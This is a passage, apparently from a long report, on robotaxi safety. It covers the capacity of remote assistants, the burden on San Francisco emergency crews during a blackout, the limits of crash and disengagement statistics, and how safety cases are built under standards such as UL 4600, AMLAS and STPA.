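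Slower work matters most when many cars need help. If 70 assistants took 40 seconds per request instead of 30, they could answer 105 requests a minute, down from 140. The researchers suggest having separate staff handle jobs such as talking to passengers. Tesla's assistants both speak to riders and help vehicles, while Waymo has a specialist team for collisions and contact with the police.

How assistants give guidance could also affect their work. Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) found no earlier study comparing methods of guidance, so in *Introducing ROADS* they had 23 participants try three ways of guiding vehicles through roadworks, with up to four vehicles needing help at once.

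Taking over a moving vehicle is harder than advising a stopped one. If a remote driver needs five seconds to understand the scene, a car at 35 mph travels 78 metres in that time. Koopman warns that remote supervisors may also become complacent after a long period with nothing to do, and react more slowly when the automated driver makes a mistake. Stopping the car before a remote helper gets involved avoids much of this problem, if there is somewhere safe to stop. *What is worse than a back seat driver?* (2026), a review of research on remote operation, argues that some proposed remote roles may need to be restricted or avoided even if they are technically possible.

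Fatigue is another concern. Aurora's assistants work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while May Mobility's assistants work shifts of under eight hours and take a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Waymo judges its assistants on correctness and handling time. Measuring handling time could encourage haste, although Waymo also withdraws an assistant's certification immediately after a mistake.

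### The burden on police and fire crews

When remote assistance fails, emergency crews may have to move the vehicle themselves. According to SFMTA, San Francisco firefighters first try to direct a car with hand signals, then speak to the company through the car's exterior speaker and microphone. If the company cannot move the car remotely, it may release control so a firefighter can drive the car away.

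The December blackout created this extra work when city staff were already busy. San Francisco's 911 dispatchers received 3,978 calls that day, about 40% more than average, and calls to the fire department rose by 58%. Most of these calls were unrelated to automated vehicles, but one dispatcher spent 53 minutes on a single call to Waymo's hotline, mostly on hold. A stalled Waymo also delayed a city transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

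At a hearing on 2 March 2026, the city's emergency director, Mary Ellen Carroll, complained that first responders were becoming "default roadside assistance". Patrick Rabbitt of the fire department said that crews could not always reach Waymo by phone and that its remote staff sometimes could not move a car, according to KQED. Waymo apologised and took responsibility for communication failures. Its representatives accepted that companies rely too much on first responders to remove disabled vehicles, according to SFCTA. But they would not commit to connecting the city's "avoid the area" messages directly to Waymo's software, or say how many extra staff the company had hired for emergencies.

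Waymo knew of two cars that first responders had moved during the blackout, and of 62 that its own roadside staff or tow trucks had retrieved. The city's records show at least four incidents in which first responders moved automated vehicles, and SFMTA believes the true number is higher. Counting moved vehicles also leaves out much of the burden, such as the hours dispatchers spent on the phone. From 1 July 2026, California law requires companies to give first responders a line that reaches a human operator within 30 seconds. That should shorten the calls, but the operator still has to be able to move the car.

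### Is remote help necessary for safety?

The companies describe remote assistance as advice that their vehicles do not need in order to drive safely. Missy Cummings, who wants federal rules to ensure backup remote operations, disagrees. According to the Cyprus Mail, she says the purpose of remote operations is to have people available when the system does not respond as it should. Siddartha Khastgir and Soyeon Kim of the University of Warwick go further, arguing that safe autonomous driving is impossible without remote operations, according to Future Transport News' *Why every robotaxi needs a backseat driver*. Koopman, in *What's the Deal with Robotaxi Remote Assistants?*, objects to company letters that imply remote staff have no responsibility for safety.

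The companies' claim that their cars do not depend on remote helpers is well supported for imminent collisions, because the cars brake without waiting for a helper. The claim is weaker for a car that has already stopped. In San Francisco, slow replies left cars standing at dark junctions, and in Austin a wrong reply sent a car past children boarding a bus. Zoox reduces the number of robotaxis available when its assistants are too busy, which is a sensible precaution but suggests that the service depends on them.

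Backup staff could have shortened the queue in San Francisco but would not have prevented the mistake in Austin, where an assistant answered incorrectly. Staffing rules would therefore need to cover the accuracy of answers as well as their speed. A regulator could also test the companies' claim by having an operator disconnect some of its cars from remote assistance during a quiet period, with staff nearby. The regulator would then count how many cars reach a place where they block nobody.

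## How much do crash statistics prove?

The remote assistant's wrong answer in Austin led a Waymo car to pass a stopped school bus. The car hit nobody, so the mistake did not affect Waymo's crash rate. Crash rates also leave out most of the trouble in San Francisco and Wuhan. They are still the best evidence on how safely robotaxis drive on ordinary days, because they measure injuries directly and, for one company, now cover hundreds of millions of miles.

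### Waymo's record against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their number of crashes with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. The counts below follow from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, a standard method for counts of rare, independent events. They allow for chance in Waymo's count but treat the human rate as exact.

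| Crash outcome | Human drivers, same distance | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |

The most recent peer-reviewed comparison that Waymo cites covers fewer miles, 56.7 million up to January 2025. In that paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks*, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025) found statistically significant reductions in injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes. The rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% below the human benchmark, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. This was also Waymo's own research, although the crash reports it used are public.

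The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a nonprofit research body funded by US car insurers, has made an independent check. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read companies' descriptions of their crashes and judged which ones a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They counted 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless Waymo miles between 2021 and 2024 (IIHS, *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). That is 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same places (TechSpot, *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers*, 2026). Allowing for chance variation in a count of 64, the reduction could be roughly 60% to 76%.

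The IIHS results vary widely by city. Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco, and 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Waymo's own figures for San Francisco show 90% fewer injury crashes. The two analyses cover different years and outcomes, but Streetsblog USA (2026) suggests that inconsistent police reporting may also contribute to the gap. The researchers judge Waymo's crashes by the same standard everywhere, but if police in one city record few minor crashes, human drivers there appear safer than they are.

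### Choices that change the result

People don't report every crash to the police. Waymo assumes that 32% of human injury crashes go unreported and raises the human rate to compensate. Dividing by 0.68 would increase that rate from about 2.56 to 3.77 crashes per million miles. Without the correction, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo doesn't make this correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes its cars look slightly worse in those comparisons.

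Robotaxi companies have had to report even trivial contacts. Excluding collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, 41% of those Waymo reported changed each vehicle's speed by less than 1 mph. Comparing all reported collisions with police records would make robotaxis look far worse than they are. IIHS therefore kept only 22% of the 736 crashes it examined across all companies.

That selection relies on descriptions that the companies write. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) used a language model to make similar judgements and found that many descriptions omit facts recorded elsewhere in the same report. Of 512 crashes for which the report named a police agency, the model classified 240 as not reportable, nearly always because the description did not mention the police. Jang also reports that police had some involvement in 16% of the crashes that IIHS judged not reportable.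 If all of those counted as reportable, and Waymo's share of them were typical, Waymo's rate would be about 2 per million miles, still half the human rate.

Location affects the comparison even more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco but 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco cars have 90% fewer injury crashes per mile than the local benchmark, but would have only 66% fewer if compared with the Phoenix one. Waymo therefore uses local rates and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most.

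The comparison cannot adjust for time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, so the comparison is unfair to Waymo if its cars do more of their driving then than people do, and too generous if they do less. It also covers only surface streets, so it excludes the freeway construction zones that Waymo's cars entered in 2026.

A comparison can also go wrong by mixing crashes with crashed vehicles. In 2022, US police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Each Waymo car in a crash counts as one crashed vehicle, so Waymo's rate should be compared with 3.3. Using 1.9 would make Waymo's advantage look much smaller.

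Waymo counts crashes regardless of who caused them. Leaving out those that other drivers caused would probably improve its figures, but it could hide a car that brakes so abruptly that others run into it. The IIHS data give little sign of such braking. Waymo's cars hit the vehicle in front 91% less often than human drivers did, and were hit from behind 40% less often. However, Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, because police data also omit uninvolved vehicles. If a driver swerved around a stalled robotaxi and hit a cyclist, the crash would not appear in the comparison.

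Empty cars also lower the injury count because nobody is inside to be hurt. In Jang's sample, 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, rising to 44% when the car had a passenger, compared with 66% for human-driven vehicles. If having a passenger in every car raised Waymo's injury crashes by the same proportion, its reduction would be about 72% instead of 82%. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment fell by a similar amount. That means empty seats cannot explain most of the reduction.

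The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so beating it does not show that a robotaxi is safer than an attentive person. A separate rate for sober drivers is hard to calculate because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The age of the cars seems to affect the comparison less. In a study with the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models.

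These choices can change Waymo's reduction in injury crashes by about ten percentage points, which is enough to affect a claim such as "five times safer" but not the claim that its cars injure fewer people per mile on city streets.

### What other companies publish

The IIHS researchers also found 50 police-reportable crashes involving Cruise, ten involving Zoox and ten involving other companies. They could not calculate crash rates for these companies because only Waymo voluntarily reports its driverless mileage. Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) reports that inconsistent data leave no common standard for judging the companies' claims.

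A little more information was available while Cruise was operating. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) compared crashes per million miles in San Francisco for Uber drivers, Waymo and Cruise, using about a million driverless miles from Waymo and three-quarters of a million from Cruise. Waymo's current benchmark for the city would predict only about five injury crashes over the distance Cruise drove, which is too few for a precise comparison.

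Jang compares the mix of crash types, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 that involved a single vehicle was 0.19 to 0.56 times the share among human drivers' crashes, depending on which crashes counted as reportable. Crashes in which a vehicle turns across another's path also made up a smaller share. But the mix doesn't show how often vehicles crash, since doubling the number of crashes of every type would leave it unchanged. Most of the data came from Waymo. The work is a single-author preprint, and the language model used to classify crashes chose the right type for only about 74% of those Jang could check.

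Baidu makes a stronger claim with less evidence. Its chief executive, Robin Li, told a business summit in November 2026 that robotaxis are roughly ten times safer than human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). The article says Apollo Go has driven more than 390 million km (about 240 million miles), but it gives no crash counts, human benchmark or method, so readers cannot check the claim.

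### Why disengagements are a poor measure

For years, the most widely available figures on automated driving were California's disengagement reports. A disengagement happens when a safety driver takes over from the system because of a technical failure or another concern. Companies with testing permits logged more than 9 million miles in the year to November 2025, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). The agency warns that it did not design the reports to compare companies.

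The number of disengagements depends heavily on the safety drivers. Suppose two companies each test an identical car for 100,000 miles, and each car would crash twice if nobody intervened. The first company's drivers take over at the slightest doubt, so they disengage the system 100 times and prevent both crashes. The second company's drivers take over only when they are sure they need to, so they disengage it ten times and prevent only one of the crashes. The second company therefore reports fewer disengagements, even though the cars are identical and it had more crashes.

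A company can also lower its disengagement count by testing on easy roads. The reports do not cover commercial service under a deployment permit, which is where the public rides. A driverless car has no safety driver to take over, so the nearest equivalent is a request for remote help.

### How many miles it takes to measure deaths

Road deaths are so rare that even a large fleet provides little evidence about them. The United States has about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles driven. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016 that a fleet would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate is no higher than the national rate.

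If deaths occur independently at a rate r per mile, the chance of no deaths in n miles is e⁻ʳⁿ. This falls to 5% when rn is about 3. If r is 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, n is 3 ÷ 0.0000000109, or about 275 million miles. A fleet with a higher death rate would have less than a 5% chance of driving that far without a death.

Waymo's total in June 2026 was just short of this distance, and since its cars drive millions of miles a week, they have presumably passed it. But that distance is enough only if there were no deaths. Waymo includes deaths in its serious-injury category and says it does not yet have enough miles to compare them separately. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles, and with two, to 578 million. The national rate also includes deaths on rural roads and freeways. If the rate on the streets where Waymo operates were half as high, each of these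 distances would double.

A very safe fleet can also fail the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. If robotaxis had a death rate 80% below the national one, they would average 0.6 deaths over that distance and have only a 55% chance of having none. Detecting a small improvement takes far more miles. Over 5 billion miles, the national rate predicts about 55 deaths, and a fleet that is 20% safer would average 44. Chance alone makes a count of 44 vary by about 6.6 (its square root), so a gap of 11 is barely large enough to detect.

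### What a software update does to the evidence

All these calculations treat the fleet as one unchanging driver, but Waymo repeatedly replaces its software. Its comparison pools the miles driven by every version, because splitting them by version would leave too few for reliable results. Pooling is reasonable if updates mostly improve the driving or leave it unchanged. But an update can also remove a safeguard, as happened when a rewritten program at the UK's air traffic provider failed on a flight plan that the original would have handled.

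Suppose a new version drives 24 million miles before it is replaced. If nobody dies, its death rate is probably below 12.5 per 100 million miles, but that limit is of little use because it is more than 11 times the national average. Injury crashes are far more informative. At Waymo's average rate, the new version would have about 16 of them, and one twice as dangerous would have about 32, a difference large enough for the company to notice. A regulator can therefore use injury crashes to watch for a bad update, but it would have to assume that deaths rise and fall with injuries.

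Waymo approves a new version by testing it against the company's own acceptance criteria before release, not by relying on crash statistics. It later uses the record on the road to check that process.

### One blackout is one trial

Judging safety from crash statistics also requires assuming that cars crash independently of one another. This is roughly true of ordinary collisions, but a blackout affects hundreds of cars that share the same software and remote assistants, so many could fail at once.

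Statisticians allow for correlated outcomes with an effective sample size, the number of independent observations that would carry the same information. For n cars it is n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. If ρ is zero, each car is a separate trial, and if it is 1, they all succeed or fail together and count as one. During San Francisco's blackout, 829 Waymo cars had long stops. If their outcomes had a correlation of only 0.1, they would provide about as much information as ten independent cars.

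The sample size for estimating the chance that a blackout stops the fleet is the number of blackouts the fleet has been through. Suppose a fleet has come through ten without trouble. If the chance of failure in each is p, the chance of ten successes is (1 − p)¹⁰, which equals 5% when p is about 0.26. Ten successes are therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure in about one blackout in four. Lowering this upper limit on p to 5% would take 59 blackouts without a failure, and lowering it to 1% would take 299.

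If ten cities each had one serious blackout a year, it would take about six years to observe 59, and by then the software, staffing and fleet would all have changed. Earlier blackouts also become less relevant as the fleet grows. Seventy remote assistants may cope easily with a blackout that affects 100 cars, but that is little evidence that they could cope with one that affects 800.

A fault shared across a fleet can stay out of the crash statistics for years. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles a year, and once every five years, on average, such a fault causes 200 injury crashes in one evening. These crashes add 0.2 per million miles to the long-run rate, which would raise Waymo's from 0.67 to 0.87, still 77% below the human benchmark. But about 82% of years would have no such evening, and the danger would not appear in their statistics.

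GHSA, the association of US state highway safety offices, argues that people should judge these vehicles by data from millions of miles, not by a viral video or an isolated incident (GHSA's *New IIHS research finds Waymo driverless vehicles crash less often than human*). This is right for ordinary crashes. In the example above, the fleet would prevent far more injuries than it caused, even with the bad evening included. But a single incident may be the only data on fleet-wide stoppages, and a city has to plan ambulance cover for an evening when one happens as well as for an average evening.

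### Measuring blocked streets

Crash statistics don't include stalled cars that nobody hits, so cities need other measures of how a fleet handles a sudden disruption. Three such measures would cover much of the harm in San Francisco.

| Measure | What to count | Published for the December blackout |
|---|---|---|
| Lane-blocking minutes | Time each car stands in a traffic lane when it could not have been waiting for ordinary traffic | 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, with no individual lengths or locations |
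| Delayed emergency vehicles | Trips that a stopped robotaxi held up, and the minutes lost | Individual cases, including an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late |
| Unresolved help requests | Requests with no answer after one minute, while the car cannot proceed | No count |

The stops that Waymo recorded total at least 3,186 minutes, or 53 hours, an unknown part of it in traffic lanes. Some minutes also matter more than others, since one car stopped outside a fire station for an hour can do more harm than 60 cars that each stop for a minute on a quiet street. Operators would therefore need to report stopped time by street and hour, along with the largest number of cars stopped at once, because an annual average per mile would again hide the blackout.

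Delays to emergency vehicles are harder to attribute to robotaxis, because ambulances travel more slowly in a blackout anyway. A city could use dispatch records and robotaxi positions to compare each delayed trip with others made nearby at the same time. Counting unresolved requests is simpler and avoids Waymo's objection to counting every request.

In February 2026, California's DMV described proposed regulations that would replace disengagement reports with other data. These data would cover immobilised driverless vehicles, miles driven in testing and in commercial service, police notices of traffic violations, and hard braking during tests. Reports of immobilised vehicles would be most useful if they gave a time and place, so that analysts could group stops that share a cause.

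Someone also has to record the blackouts, network failures and sudden closures that a fleet handles well. If the public hears only about the ones it handles badly, nobody can calculate what share of them those are.

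## How is the case for safety made before deployment?

Unreleased software has no crash record, so the company must argue from tests and predictions that the software will be safe enough. The company sets out this argument in a safety case.

### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case consists of claims about a system, evidence such as test results, and an argument that the evidence supports the claims. Companies can easily neglect the argument. Suppose an operator claims that its fleet will not obstruct a city when the traffic lights fail, and its evidence is that its cars have crossed 7,000 junctions with failed lights. Waymo's cars did that during the December blackout in San Francisco, but they also made 1,593 long stops, so the crossings alone do not support the claim.

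That evidence supports a claim about one car at one junction. A claim about the fleet needs a further premise, for example that the cars do not all depend on a resource that could run short. Once someone writes that premise down, a reviewer can object that the whole fleet shares about 70 remote assistants.

### What each standard adds

Five standards cover different parts of the case. The examples in the table all concern a car approaching a dark traffic light.

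| Standard | Edition | Subject | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | 2018 | Faults in electronics and software | The camera loses power |
| ISO 21448 | 2022 | Hazards without a fault | A working camera mistakes reflected sunlight for a lit lamp |
| UL 4600 | 2023 | What an autonomy safety case must address | The case must also cover the towing of a stranded car |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | 2024 | Machine learning in road vehicles | The training images contain too few dark signals |
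| ISO/TS 5083 | 2025 | Whole systems at Levels 3 and 4 | The developer combines the evidence on design, testing and operation |

ISO 26262 grades a hazard by its severity, how often a vehicle is exposed to it, and whether the people involved can still avoid the harm. The last criterion suits a car whose driver can brake when the cruise control fails, but an empty robotaxi has no driver. *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (Favarò, Fraade-Blanar and colleagues, 2023) notes that experts had not yet agreed how to account for the vehicle's own ability to control a dangerous event.

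ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. Developers reduce the risk in known hazardous scenarios and search for unknown ones. For example, an arrangement of cones that a car misreads becomes a known hazard when a test or incident reveals it.

*Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) describes these two standards as insufficient for Level 3 automation and above, and recommends adding UL 4600 and ISO 5083. Philip Koopman led the development of UL 4600 with Underwriters Laboratories (UL), a standards body. The standard's third edition added autonomous trucks, according to UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023).

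UL 4600 lists topics for a safety case and leaves the design to the developer. The scope statement in UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* describes the requirements as necessary but possibly not sufficient, with design teams expected to add their own topics. A company could therefore cover every listed topic and still overlook a risk such as a shortage of remote assistants.

ISO/TS 5083 covers design, testing and the period after deployment, according to ISO's *Road vehicles* (2025). But it exempts systems already in operation or development when it came out in April 2025, which appears to include the robotaxis Waymo was running by then. ISO had marked it for revision by December 2025.

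### Assuring a learned component

The University of York's AMLAS method builds a safety case for a single machine-learning component. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide it into six stages. For a model that detects dark traffic lights, they might go as follows:

1. Engineers decide which of the vehicle's safety requirements the model must meet, such as recognising a dark signal from 50 metres away.
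2. They translate the requirement into a measurable property of the model's output, for instance that it misses no more than one dark signal in 1,000.
3. They specify and collect the data, checking that it is relevant, complete, accurate and balanced.
4. They train the model and test it on data set aside for the purpose.
5. Testers try to make the model fail, using further data that its developers have not seen.
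6. Engineers install the model in the vehicle and test it with the real sensors and computers.

Each stage adds part of the written argument, and a failed test sends the engineers back to an earlier stage. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the process to a pedestrian emergency braking system and reports that the whole process produces 34 pieces of safety evidence.

Collecting complete data is difficult because each added condition multiplies the number of combinations to cover. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a model that recognises 43 kinds of road sign at seven times of day, in seven kinds of weather and with eight degrees of obstruction. Some of the 16,856 combinations will have no images. They also warn that difficult conditions seldom occur together in ordinary data. A car in normal service probably meets most unlit traffic signals one at a time, with the street lights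 still on, whereas a blackout at night turns off the signals and the street lights together.

AMLAS takes the vehicle's safety requirements as given, so the wider safety case has to justify them. This matters for the claim about the fleet because the cars that waited for answers in December had already recognised the dark signals.

### Accidents as failures of control

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed system-theoretic process analysis (STPA) to identify how accidents can happen even when every component works. STPA treats an accident as a failure of control, in which a person or machine takes an action that is unsafe in the circumstances, often because of missing or outdated information.

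The analysis has four steps. Engineers first name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They then draw a diagram showing who or what controls each part of the system, including the commands sent and the feedback returned. Next, they ask when each command would be unsafe. A controller might fail to give a necessary command, give a harmful one, give one too early or too late, or stop one too soon or continue it too long. Finally, they look for the causes of each unsafe action.

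For the claim about signal failures, one loss is an ambulance arriving late, and the hazard is robotaxis stopped where other traffic has to pass. The controllers are the cars, the remote assistants, the dispatch software and the staff who can suspend the service. The table shows one possible analysis.

| Unsafe control action | Constraint | Test before release | Indicator in service |
|---|---|---|---|
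| A car waits in a junction for an answer | It waits before the stop line, and pulls over after a minute without a reply | Withhold replies in a simulator and on a test track | Minutes that cars stand inside junctions |
| An assistant answers late | 99% of replies arrive within a minute, even in a blackout | Send staff the requests expected from a full fleet | Slowest 1% of replies in every five minutes |
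| Dispatch sends more cars into the area | The number of cars there stays within the assistants' capacity | Simulate dark signals without any official notice | Number of cars in the area each minute |
| Staff recall cars through dark junctions | Cars park nearby instead of driving to a depot | Simulate parking with realistic kerb space | Cars still in traffic lanes 15 minutes after the order |

The queue model of the blackout, in which 70 assistants can answer 140 requests a minute from 3,000 cars, can put a number on the third constraint. Allowing half a minute for each reply, a car sends a request every 5.5 minutes in the blackout area and every 30.5 minutes elsewhere. If N cars are in the area, the assistants can just keep up when

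N/5.5 + (3,000 − N)/30.5 = 140

The limit is about 280 cars. If the fleet grows to 3,500 with the same number of assistants, the limit falls to about 170, because ordinary requests from the extra cars take up more of the assistants' capacity. The operator therefore has to recalculate the limit whenever it adds cars, even if the driving software stays the same.

The fourth step is to explain why dispatch might exceed the limit. If the software relies on the city or the power company to report an outage, it will keep sending cars until one of them does. But the cars detect dark signals themselves, so dispatch could count their reports and stop sending cars after, say, ten dark signals in one district. In December, Waymo suspended rides almost six hours after the first signals failed.

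STPA depends on the diagram, so if the engineers leave out the mobile network, they will probably not ask what happens when it fails along with the traffic lights. The method also does not estimate how likely each unsafe action is, so it cannot by itself show that the remaining risk is acceptable.

### Simulation, drills and staged rollout

Simulators let developers test scenes that are rare or too dangerous to stage. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes a programme that compares the software with a model of an unimpaired driver who always watches the danger. This model is a stricter standard than the average human driver used in crash statistics. However, Favarò and colleagues acknowledge that the programme covers only conflicts that another road user starts, and only cars in full working order.

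A large number of simulated tests can give false confidence. If a car crosses 10,000 simulated dark junctions without a failure, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3 ÷ 10,000, or 0.03%. But suppose police officers direct traffic at one in 200 real dark junctions, the simulator contains no officers, and the car fails whenever an officer is directing traffic. Its real failure rate is then at least 0.5%, about 17 times that limit, and a million more simulated crossings would not reveal the problem.

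Developers can check a simulator by using it to predict past events. For the fleet claim, they could enter the conditions in San Francisco at noon on 20 December and check whether it produces roughly the delays that followed. Engineers might adjust the simulator until it reproduces that evening, so a better test would be to predict the gridlock of 4 July without changing the settings again. Hawkins and colleagues recommend recording a simulator's settings so that others can repeat a test, and suggest that the simulator may need separate approval.

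A drill can test what simulators represent badly, such as how people work under pressure. An operator could have simulated cars send requests to real assistants who are not on live duty. Full demand in the queue model is about 218 requests a minute for 70 assistants, so a drill with 35 assistants would need about 109 a minute to match the load. Each assistant would receive about three requests a minute but could answer only two.

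A citywide drill would also involve police, fire crews and 911 dispatchers, who would have to reach the company by phone and get its cars moved off closed streets. If the company knows the date in advance, it may bring in extra staff and do better than it would on an ordinary Saturday. An unannounced drill would avoid this problem but, like a real blackout, would still be only one trial.

Developers can also release new software in stages. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes how Waymo limits the conditions in which a new version may drive, gives it to part of the fleet first, caps its total mileage and divides that mileage between cities. The company then monitors whether the version performs as predicted, and can suspend some or all of the service.

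Staged rollout works well for faults that affect each car separately, but it can miss faults that appear only when many cars act alike. Suppose cars running a new software version request help every five minutes in a blackout, while cars running the old one do so every 30. If 5% of the fleet has the new version, about 40 of the 800 cars in the blackout area use it. Total demand is then about 104 requests a minute, below the assistants' capacity of 140, so no queue forms. When every car has the new version, demand reaches 218, which exceeds that capacity. Engineers could catch the problem by measuring requests per car in the first stage and multiplying by the planned fleet size.

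### How Waymo argues its case

Waymo published its method for building a safety case and deciding on releases in a 2023 paper, which does not present the case itself. The safety case's overall claim is "absence of unreasonable risk", which means the remaining risk is acceptable by society's standards. Waymo divides the hazards into three groups: those from the vehicle's architecture, such as a blind spot between sensors; those from its driving behaviour, such as passing too close to a cyclist; and those from running the service, such as an intruder getting into a car.

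For each testing method, the case includes supporting claims that the acceptance criterion (the condition the software has to meet) is reasonable and that the method provides credible evidence that the software meets it. Waymo writes the argument in tables, with columns for the evidence, its limitations, and the alternatives the company considered and rejected.

The 2025 paper lists 12 acceptance criteria, including cybersecurity, predicted collision rates, traffic law and behaviour near pedestrians. A specialist reports on each, a committee of senior leaders makes a recommendation, and a Safety Board approves the targets and the release. The board weighs the criteria together, so one poor result does not automatically stop a release. However, single events have blocked deployments.

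Impeded progress is the criterion closest to the claim about signal failures. It compares predicted stops, slowing and strandings with target rates, and accounts for delays to other vehicles and stops near fast roads. Here too, a rate can obscure a large number of stops in one evening. The long stops in December totalled at least 53 hours, but 53 hours spread over an assumed 100 million miles of driving a year is only about two seconds per 1,000 miles.

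Waymo also classes impeded progress under driving behaviour and remote assistance under the hazards of running the service. The December stops involved both. Separate reviews check whether operations and incident management can support a release, but the paper does not describe how they test the two problems together.

Other developers have published parts of their reasoning. Favarò and colleagues cite a framework from Aurora, the driverless truck company, that sets out the structure and topics of its safety case. They also cite one in which Gatik, another truck developer, commits to having its safety decision validated. According to Waymo (2025), the industry still has no consensus on how to build the case for deployment.

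### What outside auditors examined

TÜV SÜD, a German testing and certification company, has audited three of Waymo's programmes. The first audit covered Waymo's work with emergency services (Waymo (2024)). Waymo (2025) announced that two more audits, of its remote assistance and safety case programmes, had found that it followed industry best practice.

The auditors assessed the safety case by reading policy documents and interviewing staff to check that Waymo applied its own procedures consistently. They assessed remote assistance by examining training and working practices and watching operations for several days. These checks can reveal whether a company ignores its own rules, but they do not establish that the rules are adequate or that the fleet is safe. Waymo's announcement does not mention any test of how the remote assistants would cope with a citywide surge in requests.

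Waymo announced the two later audits in November 2025, a month before the blackout overloaded its remote assistants. The audits may have been accurate, since a well-trained team that follows every procedure can still be too small. The audits would have been more informative if the auditors had asked how many requests a minute the team could answer and how many the fleet might send.

The audits also used best practices from AVSC, an industry consortium, and Waymo says it has spent years contributing to such practices. Companies that have run robotaxis are an obvious source of expertise, but they may all overlook the same problem, whereas a city's fire department would probably have put the surge on the list.

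### How a safety case can mislead

People who set out to show that a system is safe may look mainly for evidence that it is. Leveson argues that safety cases encourage this confirmation bias, especially when engineers write them after finishing the design. She thinks tree-shaped diagrams of claims can make it worse by presenting each claim as independent. In the blackout, for example, the claims "assistants answer promptly" and "cars wait when uncertain" could each look sound, but the two behaviours together produced a queue.

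Favarò and colleagues accept that the criticism may apply to Waymo's tables too. To address it, Waymo includes columns for limitations and rejected alternatives, and splits the writing and review among different people. Safety specialists who did not develop the testing methods write the case, the methods' owners check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. This should catch some weak arguments, but they all work for Waymo, and outsiders cannot read the columns to see how serious the objections are. Waymo could publish the claims and limitations while keeping the detailed evidence private.

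The developer also chooses what counts as acceptable. Waymo's Safety Board approves the targets in advance, which makes it harder to lower them after a disappointing test, but the 2025 paper does not include them. Favarò and colleagues say that industry and regulators will need to agree on what to measure and then on minimum benchmarks. UN and European rules use human driving as a baseline, according to *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving Regulation* (2025). That baseline is hard to apply to the fleet claim, because human drivers do not stop in their hundreds and wait for the same 70 people.

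Koopman argues that Waymo's predictions have failed in practice. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, he writes that the company appears to have tried twice and failed to stop its cars from passing school buses. Austin's school district asked Waymo to suspend service while buses were running, and Waymo refused.

Koopman sees two possibilities. If the school-bus fault had existed for years, Waymo either did not know about it or had not fixed it. If it was new in autumn 2025, Waymo's checks failed to catch it, and the millions of safe miles driven on earlier software did not predict how the new version would behave. Either way, he asks what other serious hazards the company has missed. Stopping for a school bus is a well-known legal duty, so this was hardly one of the unknown scenarios that developers are meant to search for under ISO 21448.

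According to Koopman, Waymo says its cars have improved and were already better than human drivers around school buses. He roughly estimates that they were perhaps ten times worse. A reader of his article objects that a fleet that is much safer overall may be worth having even if it does worse in a few rare situations. That is a good argument for keeping the fleet on the road, but it doesn't rebut Koopman's point about the fixes, because a company with an excellent injury record can still be wrong when it declares a particular fault repaired.

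Unknown hazards are the hardest to argue about because nobody can list them. Waymo's criteria include the rate at which it discovers new scenarios with a high potential for injury. A statistical method called the Good–Turing estimate uses such discoveries to estimate the probability that the next situation will be of a new type. If a fleet has recorded a million unusual situations, and 50 types have each occurred exactly once, that probability is about 50 ÷ 1,000,000, or one in 20,000. A fleet that encounters a million unusual situations a week should then expect about 50 of them to be of new types.

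The estimate assumes that street conditions will stay much the same from week to week. A blackout changes them for every car in the district at once, so a low rate of discovery on ordinary days is weak evidence of how the fleet will behave during a blackout.

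## How can a decision be reconstructed after an incident?

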